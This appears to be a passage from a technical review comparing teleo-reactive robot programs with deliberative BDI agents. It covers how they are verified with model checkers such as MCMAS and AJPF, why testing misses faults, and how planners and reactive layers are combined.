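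One of Sato's programs makes a robot turn until it faces a box and then grab it. The robot's belief store contains eight yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is holding a ball and whether it sees the box on its left, so it has $2^8 = 256$ possible states. Sato checked whether some rule always applies, whether programs call one another too deeply, and whether the robot always ends up holding the box.

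The robot passed the first two checks and failed the third. In the failing run that MCMAS found, the robot is holding the ball, with the box on its right. It tries to release the ball, but its readings never change, so it keeps trying forever. MCMAS found this run because the model allowed readings to change or stay the same regardless of what the robot did.

Sato then added four rules about the environment: the readings change only when the robot acts, turning left eventually brings the box to the centre, releasing always empties the gripper, and grabbing a box in the centre always succeeds. With these rules, all three properties are true. The rules serve the same purpose as a rely condition, and the result is no more reliable than they are. For example, a gripper that sometimes sticks would make the third rule false.

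The table gives the number of reachable states for Sato's programs and the average time MCMAS took on a desktop computer, with and without such rules.

| Program | States without rules | Time | States with rules | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grabbing a box | 256 | 0.004 s | 512 | 0.017 s |
| Collecting a bottle | 32,768 | 0.006 s | 79,872 | 0.237 s |
| Collecting a bottle, with weaker rules | – | – | About 101 million | 0.140 s |
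| Building a tower of three blocks | About 8.4 million | 0.028 s | 432 | 0.506 s |

MCMAS used no more than 12 megabytes of memory for any of them. It can check 101 million states faster than 432 because it stores whole sets of states as decision diagrams instead of listing the states one by one. A diagram can be small if the set has a regular structure.

The compiler is more likely to be the bottleneck. A rule's full condition, which has to exclude all the earlier rules' conditions, gets longer further down the list and deeper in the chain of called programs. Sato reports that for some programs these conditions used up the available memory. Simplifying them at every step saved memory, but compiling could then take more than a minute.

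MCMAS found a fault in the tower program. The robot has to stack block A on B and B on C, starting with B on A and A on C. It picks up B to put it on the table and lets go while the gripper is above the table, the floor and block A at once. In the model, B is then on all three. Because B is still on A, the robot picks it up again and repeats these two actions forever. Sato accepts that a real block might not behave this way, but changed the program so that the gripper keeps moving until it is above only one thing. All three properties were then true.

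That result covers one starting arrangement. Sato's environment rules cannot express facts such as "two blocks cannot be on the same block", so the user has to enter each sensible arrangement by hand. There are only 13 for three blocks, but the number rises quickly as blocks are added.

### What a delay can do

Neither the can robot's proof nor Sato's model includes a delay between an event and the robot sensing it. Sato's model has no clock, only a sequence of action choices. Morales Illán's review reports that Lee and Durfee criticised the original T-R design over such delays in 1994.

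A three-line program is enough to show the effect. It turns a robot towards a can:

```
face(can)
  the can is straight ahead  →  do nothing
  the can is to the left     →  turn left
  always true                →  turn right
```

The program is universal because some rule always applies and each turn normally brings the can straight ahead. Suppose "straight ahead" means within 2° on either side, the robot turns at 30° per second, and each reading is 0.3 seconds old. The robot starts with the can 20° to its right.

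| Time | Where the can is | What the robot reads | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20° right | 20° right | Starts turning right |
| 0.6 s | 2° right | 11° right | Keeps turning right |
| 0.9 s | 7° left | 2° right | Stops |
| 1.03 s | 7° left | Just over 2° left | Starts turning left |
| 1.5 s | 7° right | 2° left | Stops |
| 1.63 s | 7° right | Just over 2° right | Starts turning right |

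From then on the robot swings from side to side forever. It follows every rule correctly, and with an immediate reading it would have stopped at 0.6 seconds. If $\kappa$ is the turning speed, $\tau$ the delay and $w$ the angle allowed on either side, the robot settles only if

$$\kappa\tau \leq 2w.$$

Here the robot turns 9° during the delay, but the zone it has to stop in is 4° wide. At 13° per second, it would turn 3.9° and stop inside the zone. The hysteresis that Nilsson recommends would also end the swinging if a can that had been straight ahead still counted as straight ahead until it was more than 7° off. The robot would then stop pointing 7° away from the can.

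A robot that relies on separate pictures can stall even if each picture arrives without delay. Suppose the robot keeps turning right until it sees a can, still at 30° per second, and its camera takes two pictures per second. It takes a picture every 15°, or 24 in a full turn, at the same headings each time. If it recognises only cans within 2° of straight ahead, the pictures cover 96° of the circle. The robot never recognises a can in the other 264°, so it keeps turning until its battery is empty. In practice, small variations in speed would probably let it recognise the can sooner or later, but one full turn would no longer be a safe time limit for step A.

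In the can robot's model, the robot sees a can only when pointing exactly at it, which works because the robot senses continuously and stops instantly. Dongol and colleagues had separately developed ways to reason about sensors that take samples, but these methods did not cover progress. Their early experiments suggested that progress proofs would be difficult with such sensors because the observed state and the actual state differ. Lee and Durfee's solution was to check conditions only between actions, each of which the robot completes without interruption. A programmer then knows exactly when feedback arrives, but the robot cannot react during an action.

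### Can people predict what a program will do?

A proof that the robot reaches its goal does not necessarily help a person predict its next move. The reader also has to keep track of the conditions above a rule and those in the programs that called it. For example, the can robot's rule "gripper open → drive forward" takes effect only if the depot is empty and the robot is not holding a can, sees one, and cannot yet reach it. Dongol and colleagues also wrote a version of the controller that includes these hidden conditions. They judged it more complicated and the purpose of each action harder to understand, but did not test this on other readers.

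Experiments on how well people understand T-R systems have mostly used diagrams of goals. Engineers use notations such as KAOS and i* to describe what a system should achieve before they write any code. Morales Illán and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on descriptions of T-R systems in both notations and found those in i* slightly easier to understand. They also found weaknesses in i*, so they designed an extension, TRiStar, whose diagrams a computer can translate into T-R programs. In further experiments with final-year students and experienced software developers, TRiStar was easier to understand than i*. Including professionals makes this result more useful, though the researchers were testing their own notation.

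Sánchez, Álvarez and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding statecharts into Teleo-Reactive programs to model interactions between agents*, report that T-R specifications become "barely legible" when agents interact often, and that writing them directly is error-prone. Their method lets the programmer draw these interactions as statecharts, a form of state machine, which are then translated into T-R rules that existing TeleoR systems can run. They surveyed students and report that combining the two notations was beneficial. A survey is weaker evidence than a test of whether students can work out what an agent will do, because people may prefer a notation without reading it more accurately.

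These studies all compare ways of describing T-R systems. None compares a T-R program with a deliberative agent on the same task, so experiments have not yet shown which kind of agent people can predict better.

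## How is a deliberative agent verified?

A BDI agent's next step can depend on which plans it has already tried as well as on current conditions, so it may respond differently when the same conditions recur. Testers therefore have many more cases to cover than with a T-R program that reads only current conditions, and some researchers check the BDI agent's program with a model checker instead.

### Why tests miss so much

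*On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014) describes an agent that has to get home and has plans for going by train, bicycle or bus. It walks to the station, finds that the trains are late, and tries the bus. If the buses are on strike and the rain has stopped by then, it cycles. Many BDI platforms handle failure this way. When a plan fails, the agent tries another applicable plan it has not yet used, and gives up the goal only when none is left.

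What a plan does can depend on everything the agent did before it. For example, an agent that turns to its third plan at the bus stop may have left its bicycle at the office. Testing each plan separately can miss faults that arise this way, so Winikoff and Cranefield count a set of tests as adequate only if it covers every path through the program. A path is one complete sequence of actions, including which of them fail.

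The tester must also judge each run separately, because an agent can achieve its goal by doing something wrong. For example, a traffic controller might get cars across a junction by turning all the lights green.

### Counting the paths

Winikoff and Cranefield count paths in a goal-plan tree, which *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) calls a standard abstraction of a wide range of BDI platforms. An agent achieves a goal by completing one of the plans below it in the tree, which requires every action and subgoal below that plan to succeed.

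Suppose a robot has to move a bar to a wall, and can either carry it or push it. To carry the bar, the robot opens its gripper, gets to the bar, closes the gripper, gets to the wall and opens the gripper again. The two journeys are subgoals. For each one, the robot can take a left or right route, and driving along either route is a single action. The pushing plan has the same structure, with three actions and two subgoals between them. The whole tree has 14 actions, and any of them can fail.

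With failure handling, the count from the bottom of the tree upwards is as follows:

1. A route can succeed in one way and fail in one way.
2. A subgoal can succeed in four ways: left, right, right after left fails, or left after right fails. It can fail in two ways, because both routes must fail and the robot can try them in either order.
3. A plan can succeed in 4 × 4 = 16 ways. It can fail at any of its five steps, which gives 1 + 2 + 4 + (4 × 2) + (4 × 4) = 31 ways. The last term, for instance, covers the runs in which both journeys succeed but the gripper does not open at the wall.
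4. The top goal can succeed with the first plan the robot tries, in 2 × 16 = 32 ways, or with the other plan after the first fails, in 2 × 31 × 16 = 992 ways. That makes 1,024. It fails only if both plans fail, in 2 × 31 × 31 = 1,922 ways.

The robot therefore has 2,946 possible paths. If it gave up as soon as any action failed, the same method would give 34 paths, 8 successful and 26 failed.

In general, if a goal has $j$ plans, each of which can succeed in $s$ ways and fail in $f$ ways, then with failure handling the goal can succeed in

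$$\sum_{i=1}^{j} \frac{j!}{(j-i)!}\, f^{\,i-1} s$$

ways and fail in $j!\,f^{\,j}$ ways. The failures of one level multiply together in the next, so the count grows very fast. The first row of the table is the bar robot, and the others add up the successful and failed paths that Winikoff and Cranefield give for larger trees.

| Plans per goal | Subgoals per plan | Levels of goals | Actions in the tree | Paths without failure handling | Paths with failure handling |
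|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 34 | 2,946 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 62 | 742 | $2.5 \times 10^{13}$ |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 363 | 7.9 million | $3.6 \times 10^{107}$ |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 627 | 52 billion | $1.1 \times 10^{185}$ |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 776 | 7.6 trillion | $9.1 \times 10^{157}$ |

At a thousand tests per second, covering every path of the 62-action tree would take almost 800 years.

Switching off failure handling would shrink the problem, but it would also remove a good reason for using a BDI agent. If each action of the bar robot fails one time in twenty, independently of the others, the robot fails to move the bar in 23% of runs without failure handling and in 2% with it. For the 363-action tree, Winikoff and Cranefield calculate that failure handling reduces the failure rate from 72% to 0.8%. These low failure rates also make testing harder, because a tester who simply runs the agent will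 rarely see a failure, even though most of the possible paths end in one.

The number of paths can remain very large in real programs, which are less regular than these trees, and when paths with an implausible number of failures are excluded. If at most a tenth of the actions in a run can fail, the 363-action tree still has almost $10^{48}$ paths. Winikoff and Cranefield also analysed a 57-goal workflow system at the car maker Daimler. Even with a single action in each plan, it has about 1.1 million paths without failure handling and 1.6 trillion with it. Its developers had reported that a big challenge in testing was defining conditions that led to the correct behaviour in all their scenarios.

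An ordinary procedural program without loops has fewer paths than a deliberative agent. One with 62 statements can have at most about 7 billion, and most programs of that size have far fewer.

### A weaker criterion

Covering every path is a very strict standard. In *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, Winikoff (2017) repeated the analysis for a standard that many testers regard as the minimum, which requires the tests to take every branch of the program at least once. A program with ten yes-or-no choices in a row has 1,024 paths, but two tests can take every branch if one answers yes each time and the other answers no each time.

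This standard requires only 141 tests for the 62-action tree and between 1,585 and 10,777 for the three larger trees, few enough for a developer to run. Switching off failure handling saves few tests here, unlike under the stricter standard.

Winikoff also allowed procedural programs to have exception handlers, which respond to errors much as backup plans do. Studies of real programs had found that handlers make up between 0.25% and 1% of statements. At 1%, a procedural program with 62 statements needs at most 122 tests. The BDI program needed more tests than the procedural one at three of the four sizes he compared. At the fourth size, 776 actions, the BDI program needed 1,585 tests, while the procedural program could need up to 6,940.

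Whether 141 tests are enough depends on how much the steps affect one another. Suppose the bar robot trails a power cable that catches on a pillar when the robot takes the left-hand route to the bar and then the right-hand route to the wall. Two tests, one using the left-hand route both times and the other using the right-hand route both times, would cover both branches at each choice but miss the fault.

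### Checking the program itself

A model checker can avoid some of this repetition by merging paths that lead to the same state. The bar robot can carry the bar to the wall in 16 ways, but if it keeps no record of its route, all 16 end in the same state.

*Automated verification of multi-agent programs*, by Muller, Fisher and colleagues, extends the tool Java PathFinder to check BDI agents. Java PathFinder runs a Java program, saves its state at points along the way, and returns to those points to try every other continuation. The extension, AJPF, works with agent languages whose interpreters are written with a particular Java toolkit. One of these is Gwendolen, a BDI language that Dennis and Farwer say was developed partly to test the toolkit.

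AJPF runs the code that will control the agent in operation. Sato's compiler instead translates a TeleoR program into a separate model, so an error in the translation could hide an error in the program. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still gives checking the agent's own code as an advantage of choosing a BDI agent, and adds that the check doesn't slow the agent down because it takes place before the agent is in use.

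The user states a property in temporal logic with five additional operators, which Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, define as follows:

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\mathbf{B}\,f$ | $f$ follows from the agent's beliefs |
| $\mathbf{G}\,f$ | $f$ is one of the agent's goals |
| $\mathbf{I}\,f$ | $f$ is one of its goals, and it has selected a plan for achieving $f$ |
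| $\mathbf{A}\,f$ | $f$ is the agent's most recent action on its environment |
| $\mathbf{P}\,f$ | $f$ is true in the environment, which may be a simulation |

One of their examples is a robot that searches collapsed buildings for survivors. They write

$$\mathbf{B}\,\mathit{found\_human} \Rightarrow \Diamond(\mathbf{B}\,\mathit{is\_free} \lor \mathbf{I}\,\mathit{make\_free}),$$

which means that if the robot believes it has found a trapped person, then at some point it will either believe the person is free or intend to free them. AJPF can check this by inspecting the agent's beliefs, goals and selected plans in every state. It could not check that the robot frees the person, since the rubble might be too heavy to lift.

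In the model, Dennis and colleagues replace the motors, the building and the person with a source of random perceptions. Each time the search robot checks its sensors, AJPF explores one continuation in which the robot sees a person and another in which it doesn't. The result then holds for any environment that sends the robot those perceptions. But the number of continuations doubles with each yes-or-no perception, so ten perceptions would give 1,024 continuations at every step. In practice, the user has to leave some continuations out.

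AJPF also lacks support for timed behaviour, which *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (2018) names as a weakness along with its heavy use of computing resources. A platoon is a line of vehicles that drive close together under partly automatic control, so a correct decision that comes too late could cause a crash. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016) therefore uses AJPF to check the agent's decisions and a second model checker, Uppaal, to check timing. Uppaal cannot read the agent's code, so it checks a simplified automaton based on that code. Its results apply to the real agent only if the automaton matches the program, and generating the automaton automatically with AJPF was still only planned.

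### A satellite with a broken fuel line

The most detailed case study by Dennis and colleagues concerns satellites that fly in formation in low Earth orbit. Each satellite is in view of a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass, so it must handle many problems on its own. It has thrusters along three axes, each with two fuel lines. If the pressure in one line drops, the agent can switch to the other.

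The developers had tested the program before formal verification, both in simulation, where a "gremlin" agent caused hardware failures, and in a test facility, where they pushed physical satellites off course. Verification with AJPF still revealed gaps. For instance, the program had no suitable plan for what to do if it learned that a thruster had broken after the satellite had abandoned its manoeuvre, or if a repaired thruster broke again. The developers added plans for these cases.

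The table gives some of the checks, which ran on a laptop with a 2.8 GHz processor and 8 gigabytes of memory.

| What AJPF checked | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The satellite comes to believe it is holding its position. No thruster fails. | 33 | 10 s |
| It comes to believe either this or that a thruster is broken. Any of the three may fail. | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| It comes to believe it is holding its position. One thruster may fail, and repairs always work. | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
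| A leader comes to believe that four satellites have formed a line. | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| A leader that believes they are in a square comes to believe they are in a line. | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

All the properties were true, but the first is a modest claim because it assumes that the satellite receives a path whenever it asks for one and believes it has arrived after following the path. The check therefore shows only that the agent asks for a path, follows it, and then starts to hold its position. Dennis and colleagues wanted to allow all three thrusters to fail in the third check too, but the model then became too large to build in a reasonable time.

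AJPF also did not check the planning. A separate component calculated the satellite's path, and the agent passed the result on without examining it, so Dennis and colleagues could replace every possible path with the single word "plan". The study is therefore good evidence that AJPF can check when an agent requests a plan and how the agent responds if the plan fails, but it provides no evidence about verifying an agent that searches for new sequences of actions, as the STRIPS planner does.

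To keep the model small, they also assumed that reasoning takes no time, so perceptions change only when the agent acts. The proofs therefore do not cover the case where a thruster breaks while the agent is deciding what to do.

### Choices and outcomes

All these properties concern what the agent believes. Dennis and colleagues chose this deliberately, because they think that the most important thing to verify is that an agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. No one can prove that a robot will never hurt anyone, since people and machinery can always behave in ways that the model leaves out. An engineer can, however, explore every decision that the program could make. In place of the first formula below, they propose to check the second:

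$$\Box\,\neg\mathit{bad} \qquad\qquad \Box\,\mathbf{B}\,\neg\mathit{bad}$$

The first formula means that nothing bad ever happens, and the second that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. Their paraphrase of the second, that the agent never believes something bad happens, is weaker and would be written $\Box\,\neg\mathbf{B}\,\mathit{bad}$. A robot with its camera switched off has no belief about whether someone is in its way, so it satisfies the weaker formula but not the stronger one. Anyone who relies on such a proof therefore needs to know which formula the model checker used.

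Neither formula mentions a choice. With the same operators, an engineer could write

$$\Box\,\neg(\mathbf{I}\,f \land \mathbf{B}\,\mathit{unsafe}(f)),$$

which means that the agent never intends to bring about $f$ while it believes that $f$ is unsafe. She would probably have to allow the agent a moment to drop an intention after receiving bad news, because a BDI agent updates its beliefs before it reconsiders its plans.

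A proof of this kind does not limit the harm an agent can do if its beliefs are false. For example, AJPF verified that if the search robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe that it has been in every square of a 3 × 3 grid. But each plan in the program adds the belief that the robot is in the next square just before the command to drive there. If the robot's wheels jammed and the motors reported no error, it could stay in the first square and still come to believe it had searched the whole grid.

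Dennis and colleagues give a way to get from what the robot believes to what happens. They state three assumptions separately: the robot believes it sees a person exactly when they are in the same square, it believes it is in a square exactly when it is there, and the person does not move. From these and the property that AJPF verified, an automatic prover derived that the robot will eventually find the person. Without the third assumption the proof fails, because the robot and the person might keep missing each other.

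Harm that the agent cannot represent is a harder problem. A robot with no beliefs about spilled acid can drive through a puddle of it and spread it around the building without violating the property. Adding an assumption about sensors does not help, because the robot has no belief that the assumption could link to the acid. Someone has to think of the danger first, and a proof about the agent's choices does not reveal which dangers have been left out.

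The limited proof still lets an engineer look for the cause of an accident in the sensors, the motors or the list of dangers, rather than in the program's decision-making. It also helps to answer whether an agent that replaces a pilot or an operator would make the same decisions as a person with the same information, which Dennis and colleagues consider an important question.

Explicit goals are not what makes this kind of proof possible, however. The agent needs explicit beliefs, and a T-R robot can have those too. Suppose a programmer adds the rule "a person is in front → stop" to the bar program, directly below the goal. By the formula that Clark and colleagues give for T-R programs, a robot that believes a person is in front of it either does nothing, because it also believes it has the bar, or stops. It therefore never drives towards someone it believes is there, and the proof takes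 one line. (The new rule does cost the program its regression property, since stopping brings the robot no closer to the bar.)

Explicit goals widen the range of properties that can be checked. A user of AJPF can check that a rescue robot forms the intention to free a trapped person, or that it does not drop that goal while the person is still trapped. An engineer could check whether a T-R robot starts to lift the rubble, but she could not use the same method to check whether it was lifting the rubble to free the person, because the robot has no stored intention to inspect.

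### Are reactive agents easier to verify?

Reactive agents have a reputation for being easier to verify, but the published run times are weak evidence for it. The model checker MCMAS checked one of Sato's T-R programs, with about 101 million states, in 0.14 seconds. AJPF took more than an hour to check a satellite with 16,609 states, a rate of between three and four states per second. The difference is mostly due to the tools, because MCMAS handles whole sets of states at once, while AJPF runs the agent's real code one step at a time. The tasks and computers also differed, and neither study checked both designs on one task. Winikoff and Cranefield compared deliberative agents on equal terms with procedural programs, which are not reactive agents.

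A plain T-R program has a smaller state space to check than a BDI agent. It has no memory, so a checker has to consider only the state of the world and the robot's readings. For a BDI agent, the checker must also track goals, half-finished plans and failed plans. If the bar robot from the goal-plan tree recorded separately whether each of its ten plans had failed, that record alone could have up to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ values.

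That record lets the robot try pushing the bar after carrying has failed. A T-R robot without the record might take the same blocked route forever. If its programmer fixed this by storing a fact for each failed attempt, the T-R program would have the same 1,024 combinations to check. The T-R program is therefore smaller mostly because it does less, and the difference in size shrinks when both agents have to recover from the same failures.

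The can-carrying robot and the search robot both need accurate sensors and a target that stays still. How each robot stores its goal does not make these assumptions easier to justify, so neither design has an advantage in this respect.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from comparing different kinds of property. The can robot's proof concerns an outcome with a deadline, while AJPF's results for the satellite concern beliefs and have no deadline. The effort behind the two proofs isn't directly comparable, because the can robot's proof establishes a stronger claim about a simpler agent.

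A T-R programmer who writes a new program for a new kind of goal also needs a new proof. A STRIPS-style planner, by contrast, can check its own plan before the robot moves, by applying the add and delete lists of each action in turn and testing whether the goal follows at the end. Checking the plan to grab the bar takes five steps. An engineer who has verified this checking routine once can rely on it for every goal the planner can represent, as long as the action descriptions are correct. But she does not know in advance whether the planner will find a plan for a particular goal, or how long it will take, whereas the T-R programmer can settle both questions for her one goal before the robot starts.

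## How are the two designs combined?

Robot designers have combined planning with reactive control since Shakey. Their systems differ mainly in where they keep the explicit goal and what the deliberative part passes to the reactive part.

### Plans that run like reactive programs

On Shakey, STRIPS made the plans and a second program, PLANEX, carried them out. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) gives the example of a robot in room R1 that has to fetch a box from the adjacent room R2. STRIPS finds a plan with two actions: go through the door into R2, then push the box back through it into R1.

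After each action, PLANEX has to work out which part of the plan the robot still needs. STRIPS therefore stores the plan in a triangle table, in which each row lists the facts that one action requires, and each column shows whether those facts come from the starting situation or from an earlier action. From the table, PLANEX can read off a kernel for each step, which is the set of facts that must be true for the rest of the plan to work. The box plan has three kernels, including one for the goal:

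| Kernel | What must be true | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The box is in R1 | Stop |
| 2 | The robot and the box are in R2, which has a door to R1 | Push the box into R1 |
| 1 | The robot is in R1 and the box is in R2, and a door joins the rooms | Go into R2 |

PLANEX checks the kernels backward from the goal until it finds one that is true. If someone else has moved the box into R1, the robot stops. If the box slips away and stays in R2 while the robot ends up in R1, kernel 1 is true and the robot goes back for the box. In this order, they resemble a T-R program with the goal at the top, except that the robot finishes each action before PLANEX checks the kernels again.

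STRIPS also replaces specific names in a plan with variables. In the general version of the box plan, kernel 1 requires only that the robot be in some room with a door to the box's room. If the robot ends up in a third room that also has a door to R2, PLANEX can use the same plan without calling STRIPS. When no kernel is true, STRIPS has to plan again, but a few actions typically return the robot to a point where the rest of the old plan works.

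PLANEX can correct some of the planner's mistakes. STRIPS occasionally produced a plan in which one action exactly undid the one before. The situation after these two actions is the same as before them, so PLANEX skips both.

In this design, STRIPS uses the explicit goal to construct the plan, and PLANEX only tests whether the goal is true. In *Triangle Tables*, Nilsson (1985) later reworked the tables as a general programming language for robots. A recent blog post with the same title as the original 1972 paper, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, promotes research that uses two of the paper's methods, working backward from goals and replacing names with variables. These methods produced policies that reportedly beat the state of the art in planning.

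### A planner that writes T-R programs

Nilsson suggested that a planner could extend a T-R program when none of its conditions held. His doctoral student Scott Benson built a planner that produces T-R programs in the form of trees. Benson's *Learning Action Models for Reactive Autonomous Agents* (1996) describes TRAIL, an agent that learns what its actions do and uses this knowledge to plan.

Benson's planner uses teleo-operators instead of STRIPS operators, because a STRIPS operator treats an action as a single, instantaneous change, which does not suit a durative action such as "move". Each teleo-operator describes how to achieve one effect by continuing an action for as long as necessary. Its preimage condition, like the condition of a T-R rule, must be true at the start and remain true until the effect appears. Its delete list contains the facts that the action may make false, with a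 probability for each.

The following example shows how this method could extend a program. Suppose a robot's program for fetching bar A has only three rules:

1. The robot is holding bar A → do nothing.
2. Its gripper is empty, and it is facing bar A and within reach of it → grab.
3. Its gripper is empty, and it is on the midline and facing bar A → move.

The robot is on the midline and facing bar A, but it is holding bar B, so none of the conditions is true. The planner has a teleo-operator for releasing a bar. Its preimage condition is that the robot is holding some bar, and its effect is an empty gripper. The planner works backward from the rules it already has:

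1. To make condition 2 true by releasing a bar, the robot would have to be holding a bar while facing bar A and within reach of it. Bar A is too far away, so this is false.
2. To make condition 3 true by releasing a bar, the robot would have to be holding a bar while on the midline and facing bar A. This is true now.
3. The planner adds a fourth rule, "holding a bar, on the midline and facing bar A → release".

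The robot releases bar B, which makes condition 3 true, and drives on. The new rule refers to "a bar" and not to bar B, so it will also apply if the robot is holding bar C next time.

The planner also estimates how reliable the new rule is. Suppose releasing a bar works 95% of the time, but has a 10% chance of turning the robot away from bar A. The estimate is then 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The planner rejects the rule if the estimate is below a set threshold.

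The planner starts its search from the explicit goal, which becomes the first condition of the finished program. Benson reports that planning took between a few seconds and about a minute, depending on the task. The robot's designer must provide a safe default, such as standing still, in case no rule applies during that time.

A robot can also save the results of planning so that it needs to plan less often. *Becoming Increasingly Reactive* (Mitchell, 1990) describes an architecture in which a robot uses stimulus-response rules when it can and calls a planner when it cannot. Each time it plans, it works out a new rule for that situation and similar ones. This resembles Schoppers's idea of reaction plans as caches, with a planner for situations the cache does not cover. The robot must still wait for its planner when it meets an unfamiliar situation.

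### Layers that run at the same time

In a layered architecture, the reactive part keeps controlling the robot while the deliberative part plans. Nilsson regards Shakey as an early example. Its lowest level handled reflexes, such as stopping when a touch sensor detected an object, its middle level combined simple actions into more complex behaviours, and the planner at the top arranged those behaviours in sequence. Benson, like Nilsson, places T-R programs in the middle level.

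In such a robot, the explicit goal is at the top. The planner passes down the name of a program and its arguments, such as *goto* and a location, and sensor information passes up.

The layers may select conflicting actions. The simplest solution is to give the lowest layer priority, so that the robot can stop before it hits something. But a reflex that stops the robot on contact would make a task like pushing a box impossible.

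In *TouringMachines* (Ferguson, 1992), control rules settle such conflicts. The architecture is for mobile agents that have to navigate among others. It has a reactive layer for immediate threats, a planning layer, and a modelling layer that predicts what other agents will do and checks for conflicts between goals. A control rule can hide an object from one layer or block a layer's command. In the box example, a rule could hide the box from the reactive layer while the robot was pushing it.

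The designer of such rules must consider how the layers interact. If each of three layers can propose ten actions, their proposals can combine in 1,000 ways. A rule that hides the box must stop applying when the push ends, or the robot may later drive into the box. Ferguson tested agents in a simulated world, alone and with others. One question was how closely an agent should monitor its environment, because greater sensitivity can make the agent less efficient.

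*DiPRA* (2009) describes an architecture in which goals, plans and low-level controllers compete for limited computing resources, with more going to those that seem more achievable and have more desirable results. The upper layer holds beliefs, plans and goals. It carries out a plan by activating a sequence of sensorimotor schemas, which are small controllers for particular kinds of movement. The schemas set the details of each movement and may depart from the plan if the surroundings require it. The upper layer also forms beliefs by monitoring how active the schemas are.

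The architecture controlled a simulated thief that had to steal a treasure from a 19-room house while avoiding guards. It clearly outperformed approaches without an intentional layer. This is evidence that deliberation helped in that task, but it is not evidence that competition for resources settles conflicts better than Ferguson's rules would.

In *Cross-Paradigm Analysis of Autonomous Agent Architecture*, Bryson reviews the history of several families of designs and argues that they converged on dividing an agent into modules, selecting actions through a hierarchy, and monitoring the environment in parallel. The monitoring is necessary because an agent focused on its current plan may miss a danger or an opportunity. The convergence suggests that designers found these features useful, but Bryson acknowledges that a useless feature can also spread if it belongs to an otherwise successful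 architecture.

### A planner in a commercial game

The 2005 shooting game F.E.A.R. used a planner to control its computer-run characters. Jeff Orkin, who worked on the game's AI, described the design in 2006. Each character had a state machine with only three states: going somewhere, playing an animation, and using an object, which was a special case of playing an animation.

A planner similar to STRIPS determined when a character moved from one state to another. It stored the character's explicit goal, searched for an efficient sequence of actions to achieve it, and gave the state machine a destination or an animation for each step.

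In one of Orkin's examples, an enemy tries to come through a door while the player holds it shut. When opening the door fails, the enemy makes a new plan and kicks the door. When that fails too, it plans again and dives through a window. The programmers did not have to write a transition from the kick to the dive, because the planner worked out the next action from the goal and the changed facts.

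The designers could also change a character's behaviour by changing its available actions. Orkin describes giving a soldier, an assassin and a rat the same two goals, to patrol and to kill the enemy. The rat only patrolled, because it had no action that could kill anyone.

F.E.A.R. is good evidence that a planner can be fast enough for a commercial game when the plans are short and the state machine handles movement. It isn't a controlled comparison, so it doesn't show how much better or worse the characters would have been with a larger state machine and no planner.

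### Adding to the reactive language

A designer can give the reactive program better descriptions of the world instead of adding a separate planner. Nilsson's triple-tower architecture divides an agent into towers for perception, its model of the world, and action. Sensors put simple facts at the bottom of the model tower, and rules in the perception tower combine these into more abstract facts. Teleo-reactive programs in the action tower then test facts at any level.

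Suppose the sensors report that nothing is on block C and the robot's hand is holding block D. A perception rule derives that C is clear, meaning the hand could pick it up or put another block on it. If the hand then puts D on C, C is no longer clear. A truth-maintenance system removes conclusions that no longer follow from the current facts, so the T-R programs stop acting on them.

Nilsson's example is the tower-building program *maketower*, whose explicit goal is the list of blocks the user passes to it. The architecture gives this program more abstract conditions without making it a planner.

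TeleoR, the extended T-R language that Sato's compiler translates, lets one agent work on several goals at once. The main example in Clark and Robinson's *Concurrent Task Programming of Robotic Agents in TeleoR* is an agent with two robot arms that builds several towers of blocks. Each arm can reach its own table and a shared table in the middle. One task is to build a tower on table 2, mostly with arm 2, but one of the blocks is on table 1, so arm 1 first has to move it to the shared table, where arm 2 can pick it up.

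Each task is a separate T-R program with its own goal. The tasks share their beliefs and record in them which arms and tables they are using or waiting for. A programmer marks certain procedures as task-atomic, so while one is running, no other task can use its arms or tables.

Suppose task 1 is using arm 1 and task 2 is using the shared table. Task 3 is waiting for both, and task 4, which is behind it in the queue, is waiting for arm 1 and table 1. When task 1 finishes with arm 1, task 4 could start at once, but TeleoR makes it wait because task 3 also needs the arm. Otherwise, a series of later tasks could keep task 3 waiting forever. The disadvantage is that arm 1 may stand idle until task 2 releases the shared table.

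TeleoR also prevents deadlock, in which two tasks each wait for a resource the other is using. Before a task starts a task-atomic procedure, it must acquire every resource the procedure needs, and the compiler checks that the procedure cannot use any others.

Clark and Robinson report that the program has controlled simulated arms and a real two-armed Baxter robot while people helped or hindered it. They give no completion times and do not compare it with another controller. The programmer still has to make sure that the goals are compatible, for instance that no two towers need the same block. TeleoR can share the arms between goals, but it does not select which of two conflicting goals to give up.

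Clark and Robinson plan to add rules for choosing a T-R procedure to achieve an explicit goal, as a BDI agent chooses a plan. If one procedure fails, the agent could try another. Other agents could then ask for a result, such as a particular tower, without knowing the name of the procedure that builds it.

ICARUS, an agent architecture by Pat Langley and colleagues, connects reactive skills to explicit goals. On each cycle, the agent updates its beliefs and looks for a skill that would help achieve a goal. If it finds none, it works backward from the goal to a solution and can store that solution as a new skill. Deliberation thus extends the reactive program, much as it does in Mitchell's robot.

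Robert Kowalski and Fariba Sadri translated T-R programs into abductive logic programs. Abduction is the search for assumptions that would make a statement true. Here the statement is the agent's goal, and the assumptions are that the agent performs certain actions. The translation expresses T-R rules in a logic that a deliberative agent could also use to reason about its goals, so a designer can use one language for both parts.

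### What the combination costs

Verifying one layer requires assumptions about the other. Suppose a planner treats the can-carrying robot's entire T-R program as a single action that puts a can in the depot. Dongol and colleagues' proof supports this description if the proof's assumptions hold and the program runs long enough (about 71 seconds at the example speeds). If the planner can switch to another goal every 60 seconds, the proof does not guarantee that the robot will deliver any cans, even though the T-R program is correct.

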